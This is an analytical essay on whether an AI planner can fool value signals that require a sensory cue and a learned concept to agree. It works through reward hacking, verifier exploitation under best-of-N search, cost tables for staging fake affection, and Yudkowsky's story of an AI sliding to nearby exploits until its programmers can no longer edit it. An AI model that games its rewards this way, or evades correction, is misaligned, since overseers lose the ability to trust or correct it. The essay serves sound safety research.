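# Can an agent fool both its senses and its concepts? Planners facing value signals that require a cue and a concept to agree

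## Sensory cues, learned concepts and the rule that both must agree

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve goals, and its designer has to decide what it should value. This is easy for simple goods like warmth and charge, which instruments can measure, but no instrument measures affection or trust. One proposal for giving an agent stable values of this kind uses two detectors, a simple one that responds to sensory patterns and a learned one that applies an abstract concept. The agent treats a situation as valuable only if both respond to it. The two detectors come from theories of how the brain attaches feelings to ideas. The main doubt is that a capable agent might find easy ways to satisfy both detectors without achieving what the designer intended.

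A designer might want an agent to value being cared for by the one person it lives with. Care often shows in a warm voice, a smile or a hand on the shoulder. But actors and recordings can produce the same signs without caring, and someone who works a double shift to pay for the agent's repairs may come home too tired to smile.

### Planners and the scores they chase

The agent's planner compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the best score for the effort it takes. The score comes from a reward signal, a number that another part of the system assigns to situations. The planner chooses by that number, even if it doesn't match what the designer intended. Reward hacking occurs when the agent collects a high reward without producing what the reward was supposed to track. For example, if the household agent's reward came only from a smile detector, it could get a high reward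 from a photograph of a smiling face on the wall.

A planner can fool its value signal without trying to. Suppose it estimates the value of several options with random errors, so that each estimate is right on average. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it overestimated, so the chosen option disappoints on average. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it grows with the number of options. For options that are equally good, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment at about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and about two with thirty.

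A pass-or-fail test has a similar effect even when there is only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that does harm of size *e*, measured with noise of standard deviation *e*. The system accepts the change only if the measurement shows an improvement. When the system accepts the change, the measurement overstates its true value by about 1.53*e* on average, so a harmful change looks mildly good.

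In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm generate up to 75 candidate actions at a time. A verifier predicted and scored the result of each action, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, then rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator. In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, but the accurate score of the same actions fell slightly, from just above zero to just below it. In a soda handover task, completion fell from 50% to 10%, with ten episodes at each setting.

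The team picked those tasks because they show the effect strongly. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, more search still helped a little. The robot safely completed 43.8% of tasks with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with an accurate verifier. So a flawed score often removes part of the benefit of search, and only sometimes reverses it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "reward hacking" only for this reversal, where true reward first rises and then falls as the optimization gets stronger.

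Khattar and colleagues also applied a stricter rule to a set of saved decisions. Under this rule, they dropped every action that the verifier predicted would break a safety constraint, then took the best of the rest. The number of unsafe choices that got past this filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because the larger pool held more actions that looked safe and scored well but were neither safe nor good. Any design that relies on checks could have the same problem.

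### Two ways to ground a value

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an obstacle to wiring reward directly to the idea of being cared for. On his account, the brain has a learning part, centred on the cortex, and a largely hardwired steering part in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which issues rewards and innate reactions. Everything a person knows about other people is stored in the learning part as unlabelled patterns and the links between them. The genome cannot specify a connection to "my friend is pleased with me", because that pattern forms only during life and could form anywhere. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem, and an engineer who wants to reward a concept inside a trained network faces a version of it.

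A cue check is a simple, largely fixed detector that responds to sensory patterns such as a face, a tone of voice or a touch. A designer, or evolution, can specify it in advance, but it is crude. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes discusses evidence for an innate face detector in the superior colliculus, a small visual structure in the brainstem. He argues that it really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and that faces happen to set it off.

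There is decent evidence for a crude sensory cue for faces. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found 216 neurons in that brain region that responded to pictures. The responses were fastest for three dark blobs on a bright oval, faster even than for photographs of real faces. Human newborns also prefer such patterns, and according to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, so do newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face. The interpretation is less settled. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a rival account in which newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, which would make the cue even cruder.

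In at least one group of adult macaques, the supposedly separate brainstem face detector seems to depend on the cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) showed the monkeys images of faces and other objects, matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Neurons in the colliculus responded more strongly to faces within 50 milliseconds, and their activity distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, these responses almost disappeared. The detector may also be more complex than one that responds to three blobs. In *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) report that one group of neurons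 there responds more strongly to threatening expressions and another to fearful ones. Neither group is a smile detector, but the colliculus can evidently distinguish some expressions.

The alternative is a concept check, which applies a learned, abstract category, such as "this person cares about me", to the agent's picture of the situation. It can count the double shift and the unpaid favour as signs of care, and discount the salesman's smile. But somebody has to find the concept among the agent's unlabelled patterns, and the concept keeps changing as the agent learns. The result also depends on what the agent attends to and recalls, which leaves room for rationalisation.

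A cue check has some protection here because of encapsulation, the shielding of a subsystem from the rest of what the agent knows and wants. Someone who knows that a spider is rubber may jump anyway. More sophisticated detectors can also be encapsulated. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes offers a possible account of imprinting in goslings, which follow whatever salient object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. An innate detector trains a learned one to recognise "mother" during those hours, and then the training stops for good. The object is usually a goose, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. On this account, neither later evidence that the mother is a boot nor the gosling's own wishes can retrain the detector. The resistance to wishes is the property a designer would want to keep.

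### How a cue could train a concept

Byrnes's proposal for the brain uses the crude detector as a teacher. His worked example is a spider:

1. A spider skitters across the edge of someone's view. An innate heuristic in the brainstem picks up the pattern of movement and triggers a jolt of physiological arousal. A centipede would have the same effect, and an odd-looking spider that sat still might have none.
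2. The heuristic also triggers an orienting reflex. The eyes and head turn, and attention moves involuntarily to what the eyes are seeing. If the person was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the daydream stops.
3. A "short-term predictor", a learning algorithm that Byrnes places mainly in the striatum and amygdala, receives whatever the cortex is now representing and tries to predict the arousal. The brainstem's actual reaction supplies the right answer, and the predictor adjusts towards it.
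4. The predictor learns only while attention is on visual input. During memory or imagination it still produces an output, but its learning rate is zero. The reflex and the learning switch together keep the arousal from attaching itself to Taylor Swift.
5. From then on the predictor can set off the reaction without the heuristic. A person who hears that there is a spider behind them tenses up before seeing anything.

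*Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds mechanisms for social feelings. Innate responses to cues such as faces and voices raise a flag that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of one's own species. The flag briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily sensations, and a predictor that learned from one's own feelings of pleasure now responds to how the other person seems to feel. A gate requires both signals, so the steering part registers that the other person seems pleased only when the flag is up and the predictor indicates pleasure. The resulting signal is rewarding when that person counts as a friend. Eye contact raises the flag strongly, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about you, so Byrnes argues that the same circuit also produces a drive to feel liked or admired. This drive is the part of his theory closest to what the household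 agent's designer wants.

The gate is looser than a pair of checks that must agree, because the flag has its own predictor, and merely thinking of an absent friend can raise it. Both inputs can then come from the learning system, with no face or voice present.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, had proposed a more general version of the idea, "correlation-guided proxy matching", in his 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. An innate circuit in the older, more hardwired "oldbrain" encodes a rough approximation of a concept that the learning "newbrain" will probably develop. The innate circuit and its learned counterpart tend to fire together, and this correlation lets the innate circuit locate the learned one and connect to it. The innate circuit can be very inaccurate, because it needs only to respond more to its target than to the other candidates. Cannell thinks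 a baby's face detector is little better than a detector of smiley faces. Once connected, the innate circuit benefits from everything its counterpart later learns.

For empathy and love, Cannell's list of cues includes facial expression, pupil dilation, blink rate and tone of voice. Together, these would identify the learned representation of what another person feels. The match has to happen early and in a fairly normal environment, and he interprets misdirected imprinting as the result of an abnormal one. Byrnes has disagreed with Cannell about how many innate drives people have, but in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* he calls proxy matching "very much on the right track".

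Both schemes are hypotheses about the brain. Cannell says only that evolution's solution is "likely" of this kind. Byrnes is very confident about the innate heuristics and the short-term predictors and fairly comfortable with the role of attention, but he describes his specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". His current preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the whole theory as a sketch. Adam Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" in the magazine Asterisk.

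The general design does have older support in developmental psychology. The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a theory in which an inborn face detector, Conspec, guides a cortical learner, Conlearn, towards faces. Marblestone also points to a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that learns to recognise hands using a simple cue for when one object moves another. If brains work differently, an engineer could still copy any of these designs, but would lose the main reason to expect them to work for something like care.

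### The agreement rule

The agreement rule combines the same two parts differently, counting a situation as valuable only if the cue check and the concept check both accept it. Each check is meant to catch the other's errors. A recording of a warm voice passes the cue check, but the concept check should reject it because the agent knows what a loudspeaker is. If the agent instead persuades itself that a housemate who never speaks to it is secretly devoted, the concept check may accept that, but no voice, smile or touch satisfies the cue check. The rule has a drawback even when nobody is trying to fool it, because the exhausted housemate with the double shift earns no reward either.

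The agreement rule differs from the brain theories, in which the cue trains the concept. Once Byrnes's predictor has learned about spiders, it can act alone. In his account of young children's fear of strangers, also in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the learned side can overrule the cue. The brainstem detects an adult, familiar or not, and defaults to fear, but the learned predictors can override that default if they predict safety and comfort. Under the agreement rule, neither side can act alone or overrule the other, so evidence that brains use cues to train concepts lends the rule only indirect support. A designer who trains the concept from the cue and then requires the two to agree also risks the concept having inherited the cue's errors.

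The cue check responds only to what the senses deliver now, so it can't respond to a smile that a planner imagines in a possible future. To apply the rule in advance, the planner must predict whether each check would accept the situation that a plan leads to. An agent that can make those predictions knows a good deal about what would fool the checks.

The agent could hire someone to smile, or play the right voice at the right moment. It could also avoid finding out why the person is smiling, and dwell on memories that make the smile look sincere. Some available plan may lead to a situation that passes both checks, the sensory cue and the learned concept, although nobody cares about the agent. If that plan takes less effort than earning someone's affection, a planner that picks the best score for the effort will choose it.

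## What a planner finds when both checks must pass

We can state exactly when faking care is the easier plan. Among all the situations the household agent could bring about, let *T* be those in which the person really cares about the agent, *A* those the cue check accepts, and *B* those the concept check accepts. The agreement rule rewards the agent where *A* and *B* overlap. The joint error region, (*A* ∩ *B*) \ *T*, is the part of that overlap outside *T*, where both checks accept the situation although the person does not care about the agent.

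A photograph of a smile is a false accept for the cue check only, so it lies outside this region. A hired visitor who smiles, asks how the agent's day went and has a plausible reason for coming may well be inside it.

The effort a situation takes is the effort of the easiest plan that leads to it. Suppose that every accepted situation earns the same reward, that the reward is worth the effort, and that the planner knows how much effort each situation takes and whether both checks accept it. The planner then picks the accepted situation that takes the least effort. It therefore cheats exactly when some situation in the joint error region takes less effort than every true case that both checks accept. The exhausted housemate with the double shift is a true case, but it fails the cue check, so the planner gets no reward for it.

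Computer scientists study a closely related problem in which people alter their features to pass a test. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, analyse applicants who face several pass-or-fail tests at once and make the easiest change that satisfies all of them. The household agent's planner does the same calculation, but its checks can make mistakes even without manipulation, whereas the tests in the paper's model make no mistakes about people who leave their features alone.

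The same work shows why both checks must accept at the same moment. Suppose an applicant starts at zero on two features. One test requires four times the second feature, minus three times the first, to be at least 1. The other requires the first feature to be at least 1. To pass both together, the applicant must raise both features to 1, a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the applicant can pass the first by raising the second feature to ¼, then pass the second by raising the first feature to 1, for a total distance of 1.25. The applicant would now fail the first test, but it isn't repeated. Cohen and colleagues prove that passing such tests in sequence never requires more movement than passing them together, and for some pairs of tests it requires far less. Similarly, an agent whose cue check ran in the morning and whose concept check ran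 in the evening could pass the first by playing a recording, then put the loudspeaker away and pass the second by recalling fond memories.

### Random sampling

Suppose first that the agent tries situations at random, without planning, until both checks accept one. Say that 1% of situations are true, that both checks accept all of those, and that each check wrongly accepts 5% of the rest.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the formula for a single check. If a share α of situations is true and the check wrongly accepts a share ε of the others, the false share of everything it accepts is

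(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With α = 1% and ε = 5%, about 83% of acceptances are false. The check wrongly accepts only one false situation in twenty, but false situations far outnumber true ones.

With two checks, ε becomes the share of false situations that both accept. If their errors are independent, this is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, and the share of acceptances that are false drops to about 20%. But the checks may make the same mistakes, even if each alone is as accurate as before. If they jointly accept 4% of false situations, about 80% of acceptances are false, which is hardly better than with one check. Agreement between the checks does not reveal these shared errors. In this example, the joint rate must fall below about 1% for most accepted situations to be true.

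So the accuracy of a second check is a poor guide to its value. *VStress* (2026), a method for auditing repeated verifiers, relies on the same idea that an accurate check adds little if its errors duplicate the evidence already in hand, while a weaker one can help if it fails differently. Suppose the second check were much less accurate and wrongly accepted 20% of false situations, but independently of the first. Both checks would then wrongly accept only 1% of false situations, and about half of all acceptances would be false, compared with 80% for the more accurate but overlapping check.

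A second check can lower the quality of what gets through. It helps a random sampler only if, among the situations that the first check accepts, it passes a larger share of the true ones than of the false ones. A cue check that misses a lot of quiet, tired affection therefore helps less. If it rejected half of the true cases in the example with independent errors, 33% of the accepted cases would be false instead of 20%.

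More tries don't make a random sampler worse. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws *N* candidates and picks at random among those that its verifier accepts. Its chance of ending up with a true one is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ),

where *a* is the chance that a single candidate is both true and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. With two independent checks, *a* is 1% and *s* is about 1.25%. The chance of a true case is 57% after 100 tries and 80% after 500, and there it stays. The ceiling, *a*/*s*, is simply the true share of what the checks accept.

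An accepted result is more likely to be false when real successes are scarce. Rao and colleagues had human experts re-examine solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. Where a model had needed two attempts to get a mix of accepted and rejected answers, 28% of the accepted ones were false. Where it had needed five to eight, 49% were. The model could rarely solve the problems that took many attempts, so a larger share of the acceptances were mistakes, even though the verifier hadn't become less reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern for computer programs that have to pass unit tests, and finds that if faulty programs do harm, further attempts soon make things worse overall. An agent that lives with a cold or indifferent person is in this position, because the less real care there is to find, the more likely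 it is that an accepted situation is a fake.

### Directed search

A capable planner works out how much effort each option would take instead of drawing situations at random. Suppose faking the cue takes 2 hours and faking the concept takes 3.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes how security engineers calculate such costs. If an attacker can choose between several methods, the attack costs as much as the cheapest one. If the attack needs several steps, their costs are added. So if the agent fools the cue check with a recording and separately convinces itself that the concept applies, the total cost is 5.

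That sum is too high if the tricks share a step. Suppose both fakes require hiring a visitor, which takes 1.5 hours. Faking the cue also means coaching the visitor to smile (0.5 hours), and faking the concept also means giving them a convincing history as an old friend (1.5 hours). One visitor will do for both, so the total is 3.5 hours rather than 5. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, treat an attack as a set of steps and count each step once. They also prove that finding the attack with the lowest total is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. This offers limited reassurance, because the planner only needs a fake that takes less time than acting honestly.

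The tricks can also interfere with each other. An agent that hired the visitor remembers doing so, and that memory is evidence against "this person cares about me". If overcoming that evidence adds 2 hours to the 5, the total is 7. Basic attack trees can't represent this, because in them an extra step never makes a working attack fail.

The planner's choice then depends on what honesty costs:

| What the agent must fool | Cost of the fake | If honesty costs 4 | If honesty costs 10 |
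|---|---|---|---|
| Cue check only | 2 | fakes | fakes |
| Concept check only | 3 | fakes | fakes |
| Both, with one staged situation | 3.5 | fakes | fakes |
| Both, with separate tricks | 5 | honest | fakes |
| Both, with tricks that interfere | 7 | honest | fakes |

When acting honestly costs 4, neither check alone prevents cheating, but the two together do unless one staged situation satisfies both. When acting honestly costs 10, the planner cheats in every row of the table. The table assumes that the reward is worth more than 10. Schneier points out that an attack matters only if it costs less than the prize, and the same limit applies to honest effort. If being cared for were worth only 6 to the agent, it would neither act honestly at a cost of 10 nor use interfering tricks at a cost of 7.

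Fooling both checks takes at least as much effort as fooling the harder one, because any situation that fools both also fools each one. In this example, that minimum is 3. There is no upper limit, and if no reachable situation fools both checks, the agent cannot cheat.

Adding a second check can make honesty harder, though. Suppose the designer starts with only the concept check. Earning undemonstrative care takes 2.5 units of effort and faking it takes 3, so the planner is honest. Then the designer adds the cue check. The agent now has to get visible warmth out of a tired person, which raises the effort of being honest to 4. Staging a visitor takes only 3.5, so the planner cheats.

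Displacement happens when a new check ends one exploit and the planner moves to another that passes all the checks. Even then, the new check can make cheating harder. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the thief's cheapest option becomes a $60,000 one, presumably hiring thugs, at three times the original cost. That would deter a thief who expected to find $50,000 in the safe, but not one who expected $100,000.

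### The size of the region and its cheapest point

A random sampler's error rate depends on how many false situations both checks accept, while a directed planner's choice depends on whether the easiest of those situations takes less effort than honesty. Suppose both checks wrongly accept only one false situation in 10,000, but the staged visitor, with an effort of 3.5, is among them. If real care still makes up 1% of situations, about 1% of the random sampler's acceptances would be wrong. A directed planner would go wrong every time if honesty took an effort of 4. If the checks instead shared errors on 4% of false situations, but all of these took more effort than honesty, the random sampler would be wrong about 80% of the time and the planner would never be wrong.

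Many real systems are in between. They draft candidate plans and choose the best. Suppose a planner drafts at random, discards what the checks reject and picks the remaining plan that takes the least effort. Suppose also that one in 10,000 drafts is a fake that passes both checks, and that every fake takes less effort than any honest plan. The chance that at least one fake turns up is 1% with 100 drafts, 63% with 10,000 and over 99% with 50,000. The rarity of the fakes therefore protects the designer less as the search grows, and a planner that can find the staged visitor by reasoning doesn't need such a large search.

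A designer who tested the checks in advance on 1,000 random situations would have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one of these fakes. To learn what a planner will do, the designer has to search deliberately for fakes that are easy to produce.

### Pass-or-fail checks and graded scores

So far, every accepted situation has given the same reward. Many value signals are graded, with more reward for a broader smile or stronger signs of devotion. The planner then compares reward minus effort, so it may choose a fake that takes more effort than the honest plan if the fake earns enough extra reward.

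In the table row with separate tricks, real care takes 4 hours of effort and the fake takes 5, so a planner facing pass-or-fail checks chooses real care. The result changes if the checks instead award up to 10 points, each worth one hour of effort. Real care scores 7, because a real person is sometimes distracted or in a bad mood, while a performance designed around the checks scores 10. After subtracting effort, real care yields 3 and the fake yields 5. The planner therefore spends the extra hour on the fake because it looks better than the real thing.

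The essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives the extreme example of an AI that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but making tiny molecular smiley faces would produce vastly more, so a maximiser would do that instead. A pass-or-fail rule removes this incentive because a trillion smiles get the same reward as one.

Adding two graded scores would also undo the agreement rule. A very high score on the cue check could make up for a low score on the concept check, so the agent could concentrate on whichever check was easier to satisfy.

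Recent evidence on both designs comes from training language models. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policies were simple enough for the researchers to compute exactly which features of a request had mattered, so they could score every explanation correctly while training the model on a flawed checker. One graded checker rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features where three mattered. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

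A pass-or-fail checker that tested only whether the model named the right decision led to less damage, with a final true score of 0.714. But the model learned almost nothing from it, because nearly every answer passed and 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal. In a repeat with different software, one run with this checker lost as much true quality as the run with the padding-prone checker, because nothing in the reward kept the explanations from drifting. The two checkers also measured different things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading. The size of the padding damage is uncertain too, since it was about 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeats.

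Graded scores are sometimes the better choice for picking among finished options. Iyengar shows that picking at random among accepted candidates gives the average quality of everything accepted, while picking the top scorer gives the quality of the highest-scoring candidates. Which method does better therefore depends on how good those top candidates are. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, taking the top score gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by AI judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top scorer was right only about 43% of the time, while accept-or-reject selection with a single judge call was right 46–49% of the time. For the household agent, the better method depends on whether the people who display affection most convincingly feel it or are just good at displaying it.

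A pass-or-fail reward gives the planner no reason to seek more than the minimum, so it will settle for whatever barely counts as care. A planner that can't be sure of the verdict will also weigh the reward by the chance of passing, which in effect makes the reward graded again. Suppose that real care passes both checks 80% of the time, since people have off days, and that a well-rehearsed fake passes 99% of the time. With a reward of 20 and the same costs of 4 and 5, real care is worth 0.80 × 20 − 4 = 12 and the fake is worth 0.99 × 20 − 5 = 14.8, so the planner chooses the fake because it passes more reliably. In this example real care wins only if the reward is below about 5.3, so making care very valuable to the agent also makes a reliable fake more attractive.

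### Three claims about joint errors

It is easy to slide between three claims about the agreement rule:

- A joint error exists.
- A strong enough planner will reach it.
- The second check therefore buys nothing.

A joint error is possible in principle, since an actor who never breaks character could produce every sign of care that either check examines. But this leaves open how much effort such a performance would take.

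A planner reaches a joint error only if it can find the situation, bring it about, and do so with less effort than honesty would take. Greater ability helps with the first two but doesn't settle the third. If honesty takes an effort of 4 and separate tricks take 5, a planner with perfect knowledge sees the joint error but doesn't pursue it. Greater ability may make faking easier, but it may also make the agent better company. *Goodhart's Curse* notes that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which optimising a flawed measure goes wrong. It also shows that if the measure and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest measure is still the best way to get a high true value.

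A second check can still be useful even if the joint error exists and a strong planner reaches it. Suppose the effort honesty requires varies from day to day, spread evenly between 0 and 10, the reward is always worth that effort, and the second check doesn't make honesty harder. With the cue check alone, the agent fakes whenever honesty requires more than 2, which is 80% of days. With both checks, it fakes on 65% of days if one staged situation fools both, 50% if it needs separate tricks, and 30% if the tricks interfere with each other. The planner reaches the joint error in all three cases, but adding the second check prevents faking on 15% to 50% of days. The gain is smaller if the designer starts with the concept check alone, under which the agent fakes on 70% of days.

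Something similar happens with AI judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error common to all the judges survives averaging and can't be detected from their scores alone. Search exploits this error, though under their assumptions the upper limit on the resulting overstatement grows slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the part of that limit due to search by about 1.7. They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers for each. Compared with single judges, the panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overstated the quality of its picks less. The gain in correct answers is small and only just distinguishable from zero, and the model that wrote the answers could solve only 3% of the problems. Still, the additional judges helped even though they had errors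 in common. Using the lowest of the five scores, the rule in that test most similar to requiring agreement, worked about as well as averaging them.

The second check sometimes adds no protection. This happens when the easiest way to fool the first check also fools the second. For example, a hired visitor might be the easiest source of smiles and also pass for a friend. It also happens when, on every occasion that matters, honesty takes more effort than the easiest way to fool both checks, as in the right-hand column of the table.

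The benefit can also be temporary. The calculation with honest and dishonest days assumes that the agent starts over each day. If one successful fake lets it keep the arrangement, for example by hiring the visitor on a permanent contract, then only the first dishonest day matters. If the chance of faking is 30% each day, the first dishonest day comes within ten days about 97% of the time.

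## The view that a second check only moves the exploit

Some AI safety researchers think designers should expect almost any added check to move the exploit rather than remove it. On this view, the household agent with two checks will still fake care, and the second check only affects how it does so.

### Bans and their neighbours

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. It starts out telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable it thinks of new options, and one of them is giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty, but the AI's next plan is much like the last:

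| The AI's plan | The programmers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Penalise giving heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalise the other drugs on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | Penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give the heroin | Penalise machines that do this |
| Pay humans to give it | Penalise anyone who gives such drugs without consent |
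| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | Penalise AIs that persuade people to use drugs |

After the last penalty the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting smarter until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Each plan resembles the one before because the same feature makes both score well. Heroin scored well because it easily produces intense happiness, and cocaine does the same. The AI needs no ill will for this to happen. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a genie that doesn't want to twist anyone's words. It only looks for very high scores, which tend to occur where the designer made a mistake.

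The household agent could go through a similar series. If a smile detector is its only check, it hangs up a photograph. If the designer then requires a living person, it hires a visitor. If she rules out payment, it offers the visitor a favour instead.

Yudkowsky points out that people often behave this way when a government outlaws something profitable, though he grants that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

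### Testing the argument on two checks

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. The first is that the agent chooses actions by their results, or runs some other search that can find a similar option when its first choice is blocked. The household planner does this. But the next-best option may be honest behaviour rather than another fake, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule that out. In the earlier example, a planner that can no longer rely on a recording moves to the staged visitor. If no visitor could fool both checks, the planner would be honest, because honesty takes 4 hours and separate tricks take 5.

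His second condition is a domain too rich for the designer to list every plan that is very similar to a banned one. In noughts and crosses, she can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works almost like the centre. She can't do the same for chemicals that work almost like heroin, or for ways to make somebody smile.

One reply is that a designer needn't list every exploit. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. A better robot would treat the bans as examples and work out that it shouldn't break any vase. The post's author hopes that an AI could go much further and infer from rules about vases, cats and bleach that it shouldn't imprison small children. The concept check is a learner of this kind. If it has learned that staged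 affection isn't care, it rejects the recording, the paid visitor and the visitor who came for a favour, without a separate ban for each.

How much this helps depends on what the concept check learned. As a commenter on the same post notes, learning from examples works well when the wrong rule is more complicated than the right one, as "don't break white vases" is. It works badly when the wrong rule is simpler, as "she smiles and speaks kindly" is simpler than "she cares about me". That simpler rule may also fit nearly all the examples a designer can supply, and a concept check that learned it would mostly repeat the cue check.

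The third condition is that the designer has no exact specification of what she values. A chess program can identify a won game exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. If the concept check could identify care as exactly, the designer could use it alone. She adds a cue check because she doesn't trust the concept check to be that exact, so this condition holds for almost anyone with a reason to adopt the agreement rule.

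Beliefs can also have near neighbours, which matters for the concept check. *JFK was not assassinated* (Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that gives zero probability to Kennedy's assassination. As evidence accumulates, the agent probably comes to believe that an unrepeatable and physically undetectable miracle killed him, and it then expects almost the same future as everyone else. Suppose the household agent's designer similarly prevents it from believing that a person it pays cares about it. The agent might conclude that the visitor is a devoted friend who would have come anyway, and that the money only covers the bus fare. The comparison is loose, because evidence pushes Armstrong's agent towards the neighbouring belief, whereas the household agent would have to adopt it because it wanted to.

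### What Yudkowsky recommends instead

Yudkowsky would rather have an AI choose from a set of approved strategies than from anything not on a list of bans. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how an AI might learn such a set. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers", "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19" all fit, and each is narrower than the last. A conservative learner prefers a simple rule that admits as little as possible beyond the examples.

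A conservative rule for smiles might accept only those on real human heads, and only when the person feels pleasure. This is close to an agreement rule, since a sensory pattern and an abstract condition must both hold. It excludes the tiny molecular smiley faces that a smile maximiser would otherwise make. It still allows an AI to produce smiles with heroin, even if the AI sticks to familiar methods, because heroin is an existing drug. Arbital still considers the result significantly closer to the intended goal, but warns that a strong enough search may find dangerous cases inside even a narrow boundary.

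Of the three claims about joint errors, Yudkowsky defends the first two. He expects some error to survive each patch and an agent that keeps gaining ability to reach it. He doesn't claim that patches are useless. In his story every penalty works for a while, and part of his worry is that this temporary success will persuade developers that their system is safe.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, comments on the same page that he basically agrees, but he sees this as a reason to abandon a whole family of designs rather than as a serious problem. He thinks nobody sensible will build an AI that maximises something explicit and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach looks "totally doomed". Yudkowsky answers that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thinks they will, including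 the approval-seeking agents Christiano favours.

In his comment, Christiano regards "do X but not Y" as only one kind of ad hoc stand-in for what people value. An agreement rule that joins a smile detector to a learned category looks like another. If he's right, the designer should drop the rule without waiting to see which fake the planner finds.

### Turner on agents that aim at a score

Alex Turner's 2022 objection concerns what the agent is trying to do. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

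At first the two versions of the boy act alike. Then the second version learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly overrates plans that involve the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he could find an argument so persuasive that his model of her would assign the highest score to a plan with no schoolwork in it. The first version might make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for plans like that.

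Turner calls the second boy's motivation grader-optimization, meaning that the agent's main or only aim is a high score from an evaluator. The household planner, as described here, fits this definition because it picks whatever best satisfies the checks for the effort, and the housemate's feelings affect its choice only through the checks' verdicts. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun doesn't fit, because they want the fun and use their estimate as a guide. The term also doesn't cover a designer who uses scores to train an agent, since the trained agent may come to want something else.

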